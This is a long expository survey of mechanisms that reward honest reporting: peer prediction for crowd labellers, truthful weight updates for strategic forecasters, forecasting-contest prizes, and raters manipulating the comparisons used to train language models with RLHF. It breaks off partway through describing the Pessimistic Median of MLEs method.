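*Peer prediction* pays for an answer based on how it relates statistically to other people's answers. In the first version, from 2005, the designer converts each answer into a forecast of a peer's answer and scores the forecast, much as the health agency did with people's drinking figures. This works only if everyone has the same beliefs and the designer knows them, so according to Faltings, nobody has used it in practice.

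When workers label many similar items, the company can learn what it needs to set payments from their answers. In 2013 Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed paying workers based on how often they agree on the same item, minus how often their labels for different items match. If Maya and Leo are honest and each labels 80% of comments "fine", they agree on the same comment 76% of the time. Maya's label for one comment matches Leo's label for another 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of the time, so her score is 8 percentage points. If she always says "fine" while Leo stays honest, both rates are 80% and her score is zero. If they both always say "fine", both rates are 100% and her score is still zero.

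This rule works when there are two labels and workers' answers tend to match. With more labels, the company also has to know which labels different workers tend to give the same item, for example whether one worker often labels a comment a threat when another labels it an insult.

### Paying for shared information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, put such payments on a common footing. They pay each worker the *mutual information* between their answers and a peer's, which measures how much one set of answers reveals about the other. In Claude Shannon's version, it is

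I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers. For the honest table, the two agreeing cells contribute 0.0800 and 0.0595, and the two disagreeing cells together contribute −0.0996. The total is about 0.040 bits.

The *data-processing inequality* implies that Maya cannot raise this figure by distorting her answers. Let X be what she really thinks of a comment, R her report and Y Leo's answer. Her report depends only on X and perhaps on a coin that she flips, so for anyone who already knows X, the report adds nothing about Leo's answer. Therefore

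I(R; Y) ≤ I(R, X; Y) = I(X; Y).

The first step holds because two pieces of information never reveal less than one of them alone. Here is how some of her options compare:

| What Maya does | Agreement with Leo | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Answers honestly | 76% | 0.040 bits |
| Labels half of the abusive comments "fine" | 78% | 0.017 bits |
| Always says "fine" | 80% | 0 |
| Swaps the two labels | 24% | 0.040 bits |

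The inequality holds even if Leo is dishonest. Whatever rule he uses to turn his opinions into answers, Maya does best by reporting her opinions truthfully. If he distorts his answers, the information shared between their answers falls and both earn less, so they cannot gain by agreeing to distort their opinions.

However, Maya loses no pay by swapping the labels. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that a designer with no prior knowledge of how the answers relate cannot create a truthful payment that always gives honest workers more than workers who swap labels. But swapping saves no effort, and checking a few comments would expose it.

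### Estimating it from few items

The company sees only counts of answers, not the underlying probabilities. Suppose Maya and Leo label only two comments, and the company calculates the mutual information directly from their answers. The result is 1 bit if each of them used both labels and zero otherwise. If Maya is honest, she expects 0.14 bits, because she and Leo rarely both find exactly one of two comments abusive. If she writes "abusive" for the first and "fine" for the second without reading either, she expects 0.32 bits.

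More items reduce this error, but no fixed number removes it. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average of a payment based on *k* items can exactly equal a function of the probabilities only if that function is a polynomial of degree at most *k*. Shannon's formula contains logarithms, so it isn't a polynomial. Kong and Schoenebeck's guarantee for many-item payments therefore assumes infinitely many items.

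*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) solved this problem by replacing Shannon's formula with a determinant. For Maya and Leo, the determinant of the table of probabilities is 0.08 × 0.68 − 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.04. It is zero when the answers are unrelated. If Maya distorts her answers, the new table is the old one multiplied by a matrix that describes her reporting rule. That matrix's determinant is between −1 and 1, and determinants multiply, so she can't move the result further from zero. Labelling half of the abusive comments "fine" halves it to 0.02.

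The payment takes three steps:

1. Split the items into two groups, each with at least as many items as there are possible labels.
2. In each group, count how often each pair of answers occurs, and take the determinant of the table of counts.
3. Multiply the two determinants and pay the result, scaled to a suitable amount.

On average, each determinant of counts is proportional to the true determinant. The groups are independent, so the average payment is proportional to the square of the true determinant. Squaring matters because workers with opposite tastes have a negative determinant, although their answers are just as informative as those of workers with similar tastes. In Kong's illustration with 11 items, the two determinants are −6 and −4, and the payment is their product, 24.

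If each group contains two comments, a group's determinant is 1 when both workers use both labels in the same order, −1 when they use them in opposite orders, and zero otherwise. A worker who writes "abusive, fine" without reading the comments gets 1 and −1 equally often, and so earns nothing on average.

### Four items are enough, but only just

With two possible labels, the determinant payment needs four items, and Aznag and colleagues prove that no payment of this kind works with fewer. The average payment is a polynomial that must be zero whenever the answers are unrelated, so it must contain the determinant as a factor. It must also never be negative, so the factor must appear twice. The squared determinant has degree four, which requires four items. With four or five items, the determinant payment is the only possibility, apart from its scale, but with six there are others. Kong's 2026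 follow-up found that with C labels, the minimum is 2C items.

Aznag and colleagues also reduce the noise in the payment by averaging it over all possible orders of the items. With four comments, each worker receives 8/3 if both workers use each label twice and either agree on every comment or disagree on every comment. Each receives −4/3 if each of the four possible pairs of answers occurs once, and 0 otherwise.

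Honest answers from Maya and Leo would earn 0.0256 on average, and nothing 96% of the time. To pay Maya an average of $1, the company would have to multiply the payments by 39. She would then win $104 about 1.9% of the time and owe $52 about as often. A rough calculation suggests that even with 100 shared comments, the standard deviation of her payment would be about as large as its average. Four shared comments are the minimum for honesty to be best on average, but a company needs far more if it wants workers to accept the job.

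### People who care about more than the average

When payments are this noisy, people's attitudes to risk matter. Workers may dislike losses, and platforms often pay a bonus only above a certain score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a stronger guarantee, that honesty gives workers the best chance of reaching any given score threshold. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one.

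They find that existing payments do not meet this standard without strong assumptions. One, the *peer truth serum*, pays more for agreement on rarer labels. Maya would earn 1/0.2 = 5 when she and Leo both say "abusive" and 1/0.8 = 1.25 when both say "fine". She earns 1.25 per comment on average if she is honest and 1 if she always says "abusive". But her chance of getting 5 is 8% if she is honest and 20% if she always says "abusive", so always saying "abusive" is better for her if only a 5 counts towards a bonus.

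The company can fix this with a lottery in which her probability of winning a fixed prize is her score divided by 5. Her chance of winning is then 25% if she is honest and 20% if she always says "abusive", and everyone who wants the prize prefers the higher chance. The lottery adds noise, though, which makes it harder to distinguish careful workers from careless ones. Dividing the items into groups and holding a separate lottery for each recovers some of the lost precision.

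For two labels, Zhang and colleagues propose *enforced agreement*, a more precise method. The company decides in advance how many times each label should appear. If Maya uses one too often, the company flips some of her answers at random before scoring her for agreement with Leo. Suppose it requires 20 "abusive" labels per 100 comments. If she always says "fine", the company flips 20 of her answers and she agrees with Leo on about 68 comments. If she is honest, it flips only a few and she agrees with him on about 75. The method meets the stronger standard if the workers' answers are positively related. With three or more labels, it makes honesty best only on average. The method in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) meets the stronger standard for rankings, under some common models of how people rank things.

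### Asking for predictions as well

If the company has only one question, it cannot compare answers across items, but it can use the *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004. The company asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards accurate predictions and scores each answer by the logarithm of the share of people who gave it divided by the geometric average of the predicted shares. If 30% of people call a comment abusive and everyone predicted 20%, "abusive" scores log(30/20) = 0.41 and "fine" scores log(70/80) = −0.13.

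This favours honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. If Maya finds a comment abusive, she expects 40% of others to agree. She also knows that people who find it acceptable will predict that only 15% find it abusive. So she expects "abusive" to be more common than predicted, even though she expects to be in the minority.

Kong and Schoenebeck derive the result from the data-processing inequality, but it requires a very large number of respondents. Faltings cites an example in which the method fails with few respondents, and later variants that work with three. All of these methods require extra work from people on every question.

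### When workers share a cue

Under all the many-item payments above, laziness can still be an equilibrium. If Leo labels everything "fine", Maya earns nothing extra by reading, so she has no reason to read either. The determinant payment at least makes this outcome unattractive by paying them both zero.

Other ways to coordinate pay better than honesty. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) considers two workers who see the whole batch before they answer. Their honest opinions always match, and each label is equally common. With four items, honest answers earn them 1/4 on average under the determinant payment, but if both write "abusive, fine, abusive, fine" without reading the comments, they get 1 every time. Honesty is still Maya's best choice if Leo applies the same rule to every comment separately. Kong's version also gives each worker the items in a different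 random order, so they can't coordinate by position.

It does not stop workers from earning more by labeling items according to an irrelevant feature. Suppose a fifth of the comments contain a link, and links have nothing to do with abuse. If Maya and Leo call exactly those comments abusive, they always agree, and their determinant is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Their average payment is then 16 times what honest workers get, and they only have to check each comment for a link.

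Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that any payment based only on the reports has this problem in some settings if the designer doesn't know how the answers are distributed. In those settings, everyone earns more by using a cue that takes little effort to observe than by being honest. They describe the laboratory evidence on peer prediction as mixed, with participants reporting truthfully in several studies but colluding on uninformative answers in another.

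*Crowd & Prejudice* (Della Penna and Reid, 2012) gives an impossibility result for workers who want the company to think they are well informed so that it keeps hiring them. The paper's example is a translation task in which workers assume a foreign word means the same as a similar-sounding word in their own language. Suppose that in one case all the workers know the right answers and report them. In another, they all follow the prejudice, and their reports happen to have the same distribution. The company's records look the same in both cases, so it must either accept the prejudiced workers or reject the honest ones.

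### Checking a few labels

Both papers recommend obtaining some trusted labels. The company can use these labels to identify workers who rely on the cue, and then judge other workers by comparing them with the ones it identified.

Gao and colleagues compare two ways to pay workers when a random share of the items is checked against trusted labels. One scores workers against their peers on the remaining items, and the other pays a flat amount for them. They show that the flat payment needs fewer trusted labels than every suitable peer-prediction method they knew of, which did not include the later determinant payment. Workers on flat pay gain nothing by coordinating, because their earnings don't depend on other workers. They can gain from it under peer prediction, so the checks must also outweigh that gain.

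Checks can still be expensive. Suppose the trusted labels are as noisy as Leo's, Maya values the effort of reading a comment at one cent, and the company checks 5% of the comments. Her score is her agreement on the same comment minus her agreement on different ones, which averages 0.08 if she reads and zero if she doesn't. The company must therefore pay at least $2.50 for a full point to make reading worth her effort, because 0.05 × 0.08 × $2.50 = $0.01.

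Della Penna and Reid note that knowing the cue itself also helps. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) use this against workers who copy their answers from a language model in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. They cite an estimate that as many as 40% of workers on one platform did so in a summarising task. In their method, the company labels the comments with its own model and compares workers only on comments that the model labelled the same way. A worker who copies that model then agrees with her peers as often on different comments as on the same one, so her score is zero.

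The method fails if the workers' models share errors that the company's model doesn't make. In tests on two datasets with subjective labels, some of this shared error usually remained. But when the workers and the company used the same model, human answers were still more strongly related to each other than copied answers were. The method therefore detects workers who copy or guess on some items, but it may miss someone who forms an honest opinion and then blends it with the model's answer.

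### What the trained model gains

Payments can help the company decide whose labels to use. Kong proves that better workers earn more on average if at least three workers give informative answers and their mistakes are independent once the true label is fixed. The difference between two workers' expected payments is proportional to the difference in how closely their answers track the truth, measured by the squared determinant. The company could give the higher earners' labels more weight, but only after the workers have labeled enough items to average out the noise.

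Informative labels may still be wrong in a consistent direction. Maya and Leo's table could arise in either of these cases:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that are truly abusive | 20% | 50% |
| Abusive comments that each worker flags | 60% | 40% |
| Fine comments that each worker flags | 10% | 0% |
| Accuracy of one worker's labels | 84% | 70% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote of five workers | 93% | 66% |

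The workers are honest and earn the same in both cases. But a filter trained on majority votes would be fairly good in case A, while in case B it would learn to let most abuse through, and adding more workers would make it worse. With answers from three workers, the company could tell the cases apart if the workers' mistakes were independent, but often they aren't. If most workers honestly mistake a dialect for abuse, their answers agree, they are rewarded for agreeing, and the filter learns the same mistake.

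The form of the question can also distort honest opinions. Comments vary in how abusive they are, so each worker has to choose a cut-off for labeling one abusive. Frongillo notes that the determinant payment is then generally no longer truthful. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that only certain cut-offs can be equilibria. The cut-off in the company's definition of abuse may not be among them.

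Finally, some workers care about the filter as well as their pay. Suppose Maya expects $1 under the determinant payment for labelling a batch honestly. If she calls half of the abusive comments "fine" to weaken the filter, the determinant halves and her expected payment falls to 25 cents. She will lie if a weaker filter is worth more than 75 cents to her.

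## Forecasters competing for weight in an online learner

A designer who collects forecasts soon finds out what happened, whereas the company that bought labels for abusive comments had no way to check them. A proper scoring rule therefore makes honesty the best strategy for forecasters who care only about their pay. But many forecasters also want influence over the designer's later predictions. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) gives the example of FiveThirtyEight, which combined election polls and published ratings of the pollsters. A pollster with a low rating could lose future business.

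### Multiplicative weights

Suppose a sports website publishes one probability for each game, based on the forecasts of K people. Each forecaster starts with a weight of 1. After every game, the website multiplies each weight by

1 − η × loss,

where the loss measures how far the forecast was from the outcome (1 or 0), and η is a learning rate of at most 1/2. For the next game, it either publishes the weighted average of the forecasts or follows one forecaster, chosen at random in proportion to the weights.

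If the forecasters are honest and the website sets η well, its regret over T games relative to the best single forecaster is at most of order √(T ln K). The regret per game shrinks towards zero as T grows, so researchers call such a method *no-regret*.

The loss function determines whether forecasters will be honest, just as it does when they are paid for accuracy. A forecaster who believes the home team will win with probability 0.7 and reports r has an expected absolute loss of 0.7 − 0.4r, which she minimizes by reporting 1, whereas she minimizes her expected squared loss by reporting 0.7.

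Rounding like this can lose useful information. In an example from Roughgarden and Schrijvers, one forecaster believes 0.49 and another believes 1. Under absolute loss they report 0 and 1, so with equal weights the website's average is 0.5. If they had reported their beliefs, it would have been 0.745.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that a multiplicative weight update is truthful exactly when the multiplier is a proper scoring rule. A forecaster's expected new weight is her current weight times the expected multiplier, so the multiplier works like a payment. The multiplier must also stay positive, which rules out unbounded scores such as the logarithmic one. Honest reporting also maximises the total expected weight of any group of forecasters, because each member's multiplier depends only on her own forecast and the outcome.

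### Why absolute loss is harder

A website that measures its error by squared loss can therefore use the standard rule. But absolute loss is natural for a website that has to name a winner. If it names the home team with probability q, the absolute loss of q is the probability that it names the wrong team.

The website could update the weights with a proper scoring rule and still measure its own performance by absolute loss. Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that its regret then need not vanish. Suppose it uses squared loss for the weights, and three forecasters honestly report the following:

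| Games | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–800 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Whichever the website considers less likely |
| 801–900 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the first 800 games, B and C take turns being wrong. Each of the three forecasters has a total absolute loss of 400, but A's squared loss is 200, while B's and C's are each 400. A therefore has the most weight. In the last 100 games A is always wrong, but her squared loss rises only to 300, so she still outweighs B, who is always right. The website favors the wrong outcome or is undecided in all 900 games, so its expected absolute loss is at least 450, compared with B's total of 400. With ten times as many games, the gap would be ten times as large.

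Other proper scoring rules have a similar problem. To give a strict incentive for honesty, a rule that treats the two outcomes alike must give someone who believes 0.5 more expected weight for reporting 0.5 than for reporting 0 or 1. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 therefore ends up with more weight than one who always reports 0 or 1 and is wrong half the time, although their absolute losses are equal. For rules that treat the outcomes differently, a different example is needed to show that two forecasters with equal losses can end up with different weights.

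Dropping the requirement that forecasters report truthfully does not solve the problem. Under the standard rule with absolute loss, a forecaster who reports 0 may believe 0 or 0.49. Suppose one forecaster always reports 0, another always reports 1, and the outcome is always the one the website considers less likely. Over 1,000 games, the website's expected absolute loss is at least 500. Suppose also that in each game the forecaster who was wrong believed almost exactly 0.5 and the other was certain. The two forecasters' true losses then add up to about 500, so the better one lost at most about 250.

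The revelation principle does not extend the first result to untruthful rules here, because a forecaster's report determines both their weight and the website's prediction. Roughgarden and Schrijvers therefore prove the second result directly. They assume each belief leads to a single best report, and this report either changes continuously with the belief or sometimes fails to rise when the belief rises. The theorem covers the usual weight-update algorithms, but not every way to combine forecasts.

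They also give truthful rules with weaker guarantees. If the website may randomise, one rule's long-run loss is at most 2.62 times the best forecaster's. If the website must always name a winner outright, another rule's loss is at most 3.41 times the best forecaster's. In that case, the standard rule's loss can be four times the best forecaster's, compared with twice if everyone were honest.

Typical results may be much better. In a simulation with ten forecasters who switched between good and bad spells, the truthful rules' loss after 200,000 rounds was about 1.003 times the best forecaster's. The standard rule's loss was 1.14 times the best forecaster's, because the simulated forecasters rounded their beliefs to 0 or 1.

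### When forecasters want a larger share

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) argue in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that forecasters care about their share of the total weight, since doubling everyone's weight gives nobody more influence. If forecasters care about shares, the standard rule can reward misreporting even under squared loss.

Suppose ten forecasters have equal weights, η is 1/2, and nine of them report a probability of 0 that the home team wins. The tenth believes the probability is 0.5. If the home team wins, the other nine lose half their weight, so each unit of weight she keeps gives her a larger share of the total. She therefore does better by reporting a probability above 0.5. Her best report is about 0.62, which gives her an expected share of 12.66%, compared with 12.57% if she reports 0.5.

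Freeman and colleagues fix this with a *wagering mechanism*, a betting scheme in which people stake money on their forecasts and the total paid out equals the total staked. In their version, each forecaster stakes a fraction η of her current share, and the new share is

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own loss − average loss)),

where the average weights each forecaster's loss by their share. The shares still add up to 1, so the website does not have to rescale them. A forecaster's new share falls in a straight line as her own squared loss rises, so she wants to minimise her expected squared loss. In the example, reporting 0.62 instead of 0.5 now lowers her expected share from 11.13% to 11.06%.

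The same formula keeps regret low. The best forecaster's share starts at 1/K and cannot exceed 1. It grows by a factor of roughly 1 + η for each unit her loss falls below the average, so her total advantage over the average is at most about (ln K)/η, plus a correction of at most ηT. With the best choice of η, regret is at most 2√(T ln K).

This matches the best possible order for loss functions in general. But for squared loss, if forecasters are honest, the Hedge algorithm has regret of order ln K, which does not grow with the number of games. Freeman and colleagues left open whether a truthful rule can do as well.

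The guarantee is also weak over a single season. With ten forecasters and 267 games, it allows a regret of about 50, or 0.19 per game, while always reporting 0.5 gives a loss of only 0.25 per game.

The results on real forecasts were better. Freeman and colleagues used two seasons of a FiveThirtyEight contest on American football, each with 267 games. More than 15,000 people took part each season, but only 302 in one season and 375 in the other forecast every game. For each group size, the researchers drew ten random groups from those who had forecast every game and ran each algorithm 50 times per group. The truthful rule had almost the same regret as standard multiplicative weights, and both did worse than Hedge.

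Every algorithm received the same forecasts, so the experiment measures the loss in performance from using the truthful rule, but not any gain from making people honest. The contest had a public leaderboard, so some of the forecasts may already have been strategic.

Freeman and colleagues also study a website that gets a forecast only from the forecaster it selects, which makes this a bandit problem like the one in the advertising auctions. In this setting, their truthful rule has regret of order T^(2/3), compared with T^(1/2) for the usual algorithm, though it did only slightly worse on the football data.

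### Looking more than one game ahead

These results assume that forecasters care only about their share in the next game. A forecaster who looks further ahead can gain by lying under Freeman and colleagues' rule. In their example, one of two forecasters believes the probability is 0.7 in the first game and 0.6 in the second, while her rival reports 0.4 and then 0. She expects to beat him in the second game, and she gains most from it if they enter with equal shares. Reporting slightly below 0.7 in the first game keeps their shares closer together.

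The incentive is tiny. With η = 1/2, her best first report is about 0.694, which raises her expected final share by about four millionths. Freeman and colleagues do not rule out larger gains in other cases, but they expect their rule to be the better choice in practice.

In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) prove a more general result for forward-looking forecasters. It covers a common family of algorithms that use *regularisation*, a penalty that stops any single forecast from changing the weights much. With suitable versions of these algorithms, any report far enough from a forecaster's belief is worse for her than some other report, whatever the others do. The website's regret against the forecasters' true beliefs is of order √T. The proof assumes that forecasters would not change their beliefs if they saw other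 people's forecasts.

Exact honesty took longer to achieve. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, present the first no-regret rule that makes honesty strictly best for forward-looking forecasters. Before each game, the website does the following:

1. For every past game, it picks one forecaster at random and gives them a penalty point with probability 1/2 + loss/4.
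2. It follows the forecaster with the fewest points, breaking ties at random.
3. It discards the points and draws new ones before the next game.

A forecast affects only the forecaster's own chance of a penalty point for that game. Fewer points are always better for her, whichever future game she cares about, so she wants to minimize her expected loss on every game.

The rule uses only one person's loss from each past game, so it learns slowly when there are many forecasters. Its regret is of order √(TK) log T. With 100 forecasters, √K is 10, while the corresponding factor with honest forecasters, √(ln K), is about 2.1. Drawing a separate penalty for every forecaster would use more information, but Komiyama and colleagues show that this can reward lying, because all the penalties depend on the same outcome. They suspect, but have not proved, that no exactly truthful rule can avoid the factor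 of √K.

Their guarantee also requires forecasters to treat the games as unrelated. Suppose a forecaster thinks her rival's model will either work all season or fail all season. She can overtake him only if it fails, so her best first forecast is the one that does well in that case, and it may differ from what she believes overall. Election forecasts have the same problem, since a polling error in one state often appears in others.

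### Contests with one prize

Many organisers give a prize to whoever has the best total score. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) that one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is easier to administer. But a single prize rewards risk-taking. Suppose two people forecast one event, and the first thinks its probability is 80% while the second thinks it is 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a probability of 20%. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has a probability of 80%.

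People do this in real contests. The winner of a 2017 college basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a data science platform, said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries and searched for the submission most likely to win a prize.

Exaggeration can sometimes help the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average is more accurate when forecasters exaggerate than when they report honestly. However, better ways of combining forecasts can take advantage of honest reports.

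Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that, contrary to a common belief, forecasters don't necessarily become honest even when a contest covers many events. Suppose one forecaster knows that each event has a 90% chance of going a particular way, while her rival knows nothing and always reports 0.5. Under squared error, she beats him if more than 70% of the events go the likelier way. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.9 worsens her average score but makes her more likely to beat him, because she then needs only 60%.

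However, the benefit of hedging in this example soon becomes negligible as the number of events grows. With ten events, hedging raises her chance of winning from about 96% to 99%. With 32 events, honest reporting alone gives her a 99.92% chance. A long contest may therefore find the best forecaster, but the organiser cannot assume that the winner's reported probabilities are what the winner believes.

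Monroe and colleagues also find that two closely matched forecasters are nearly honest if they are uncertain enough about each other's scores. With more competitors, even a good forecaster has to beat the luckiest rival, which again encourages exaggeration. They suggest showing less on the leaderboard, since people who know they are far ahead or far behind have more reason to distort their forecasts.

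Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best without using chance. Their solution for a single event gives each of n forecasters a probability of winning equal to

1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n.

In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, the first forecaster expects to win 50.5% of the time if she is honest and 48.5% if she reports 1. But the better forecaster wins only slightly more often. When there are many events, Witkowski and colleagues hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Forecasters then do best by being honest if they treat the events as unrelated, and the most accurate forecaster almost certainly wins if there are enough events.

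Suppose an organiser with 100 forecasters wants a 95% chance of choosing one whose mean squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best. Frongillo and colleagues' bound for the lotteries requires about 444,000 events. If everyone were honest, about 1,500 would be enough for the ordinary highest-score rule. The Kaggle contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 events. Frongillo and colleagues show that their regularised algorithms need the same order of events as they would with honest forecasters, but forecasters are then only approximately honest.

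*WOMAC* (2025) proposes scoring forecasts against an estimate of the true probability instead of the outcome. Forecasters gain from exaggerating because a single outcome is partly luck. If the organiser could score people against the true probability itself, someone who correctly reported 0.5 for a coin toss would beat rivals who reported 0.1 and 0.9, whichever way the coin landed. The paper proves that honesty would then be an equilibrium for a wide range of beliefs. The organiser does not know the true probability, so the mechanism estimates it from the distribution of the experts' predictions, and the estimate may be wrong if most of them exaggerate.

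## Raters whose comparisons train a language model

A company that trains a chatbot may ask people which of two replies to a grieving user is kinder. A sports website can score its forecasters once it learns who won, but the company often has no such result to check the answers against. Like search raters, the people comparing replies each give many answers and may care how the shared model behaves.

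The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF):

1. Raters see a prompt with two responses and choose the one they prefer.
2. The company fits a *reward model*, which gives every response a score, to these choices.
3. It trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for moving far from where it started. Researchers call the result a *policy*, meaning a rule for responding to each prompt.

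The second step normally relies on the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which a rater prefers response *a* to response *b* with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

where u(a) and u(b) are the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%.

Companies increasingly train language models on rewards that a program can verify and on data from other models. But human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*.

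### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on the pooled choices of raters who disagree ranks responses by *Borda count*, the average probability that a rater prefers a given response to another one. When the model fits the data best, the number of wins it predicts for each response equals the number that response actually had. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the responses that win most often get the highest scores. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

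Borda count is an old voting rule, and voters can manipulate it. Suppose Omar makes 60% of the comparisons for each pair of responses and Nora makes 40%. Omar ranks the responses A, B, C, and Nora ranks them B, A, C. Both always choose the response they prefer, but Nora considers pretending that A is the worst:

| | Nora is honest | Nora ranks B, C, A |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 60% |
| A beats C | 100% | 60% |
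| B beats C | 100% | 100% |
| Borda count of A | 80% | 60% |
| Borda count of B | 70% | 70% |
| Borda count of C | 0% | 20% |

If the company trains the chatbot to give the highest-scoring response, Nora's lie changes that response from A to B. She lies only when she compares A with C, a response that neither rater wants, and never about whether A is better than B.

Borda count also does not account for how much a response matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The students who need the grant lose far more than the others gain. Fitting numerical ratings by least squares would recover the average value of each response, but people would then have a reason to exaggerate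 their ratings to shift the average.

### How the chatbot uses the scores

Nora gains because the company always uses the top response. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study a model that instead chooses between two responses at random, with the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The model is given the same mix of pairs in use as in training. They assume that each person's values are a weighted sum of known features of the responses.

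Suppose Nora values B at 10, A at 6 and C at 0. Under these assumptions, her lie lowers her average value from about 7.9 to 7.1, because the model now chooses C more often. If the company always used the top response, the same lie would raise her value from 6 to 10. Actual RLHF falls between these cases because it pushes the policy towards high scores but penalises large changes. The incentive to misrank therefore depends partly on how hard the company optimises.

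Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in their setting, honesty is best for raters who always choose the response they prefer. A rater whose choices are noisy can do better by answering dishonestly. Suppose she values one response 1 unit more than another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she would choose it 73% of the time. By choosing it every time, she pulls the language model further towards her own view.

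When raters are decisive and all label the same mix of prompts, a single ordinary model trained by pooled RLHF has the same average effect as a random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random for each query and follows their choice. In the worst case, pooled RLHF loses almost all the value that the best policy would provide. This happens when a few people care a great deal about something that a large majority weakly opposes, as with the Pell Grant. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that pooled RLHF lost only a limited share of that value on four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. Some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data still did worse than if the model had chosen at random.

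### One rater against ten

A company could estimate each rater's preferences separately and then choose the policy with the highest total value. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single rater can ruin this method.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that a response's value to a rater is a weighted sum of its features. An honest rater chooses between responses with the Bradley–Terry probabilities for her true weights, and a dishonest rater uses some other weights. A method is strategyproof here if using false weights never raises a rater's expected value. They define honesty by probabilities rather than individual labels because a rater who changes a label may be correcting a slip. As a result, a rater with a mild preference counts as honest only if she sometimes chooses the response she likes less.

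Here is a version of their example with eleven raters. The method allows weights of up to 10.

| | Accuracy | Jokes | Bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Response B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.99 |

Ten raters care only about accuracy, which they give a weight of 1. The eleventh, Tom, cares only about jokes, which he also gives a weight of 1. If everybody is honest, A has a total value of 9.8 and B has 0.1, so the company trains its model to give A. But if Tom's labels imply a weight of 10 on bullet points and 0 on everything else, B's reported total rises to 9.9, and the company trains the model to give B instead. Tom gains 0.1, while the other raters lose a total of 9.8.

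No other rater cares about bullet points, so no one else's labels offset Tom's. He can signal a large weight without stating one by choosing the response with more bullet points almost every time, because more consistent choices imply a stronger preference under the Bradley–Terry model. If two responses differ by 0.5 on a feature, a rater who gives that feature a weight of 10 chooses the higher one 99.3% of the time, compared with 62% for a weight of 1.

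The damage is this large only because the others' preferences are weak compared with the maximum. If they gave accuracy a weight of 2, A's total would be 19.6 and Tom could not overturn it.

### Why honesty can cost a factor of *k*

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method sometimes achieves only 1/*k* of the best possible total value, no matter how many labels it uses.

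The proof uses a case where RLHF amounts to an election. One prompt has many possible responses, and each response has its own feature, so raters can rank them in any order. Each rater values their favourite at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and everything else at almost 0. A strategyproof method is then a strategyproof voting rule, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, either it is a dictatorship or at most two responses can ever win.

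- If only two responses can win, the method does very badly when every rater values both at almost 0.
- If one rater is a dictator, suppose she ranks A first and B second, while the other nine rank B first and A last. The method chooses A, which has a total value of about 1. B's total is almost 10.

In the example for lotteries, every rater has a different favourite but all have the same second choice. Choosing a random rater's favourite gives a total of about 1, while the shared second choice would give almost *k*. Choosing a random manager did much better in the spam-filter problem, where everyone was judging the same messages, but here the raters' values need not be related.

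However, the proof for lotteries has a gap. It relies on a theorem about rules under which honesty is best for every strength of preference that fits a given ranking, but the construction checks only one set of strengths per ranking. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that nobody has described all the strategyproof lotteries for people who care about expected value.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

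To avoid the impossibility result, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. Their method is called the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, where an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's labels most probable. It has four steps:

1. Find the MLE for each rater from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights behind the labels. The region shrinks as the rater labels more pairs.
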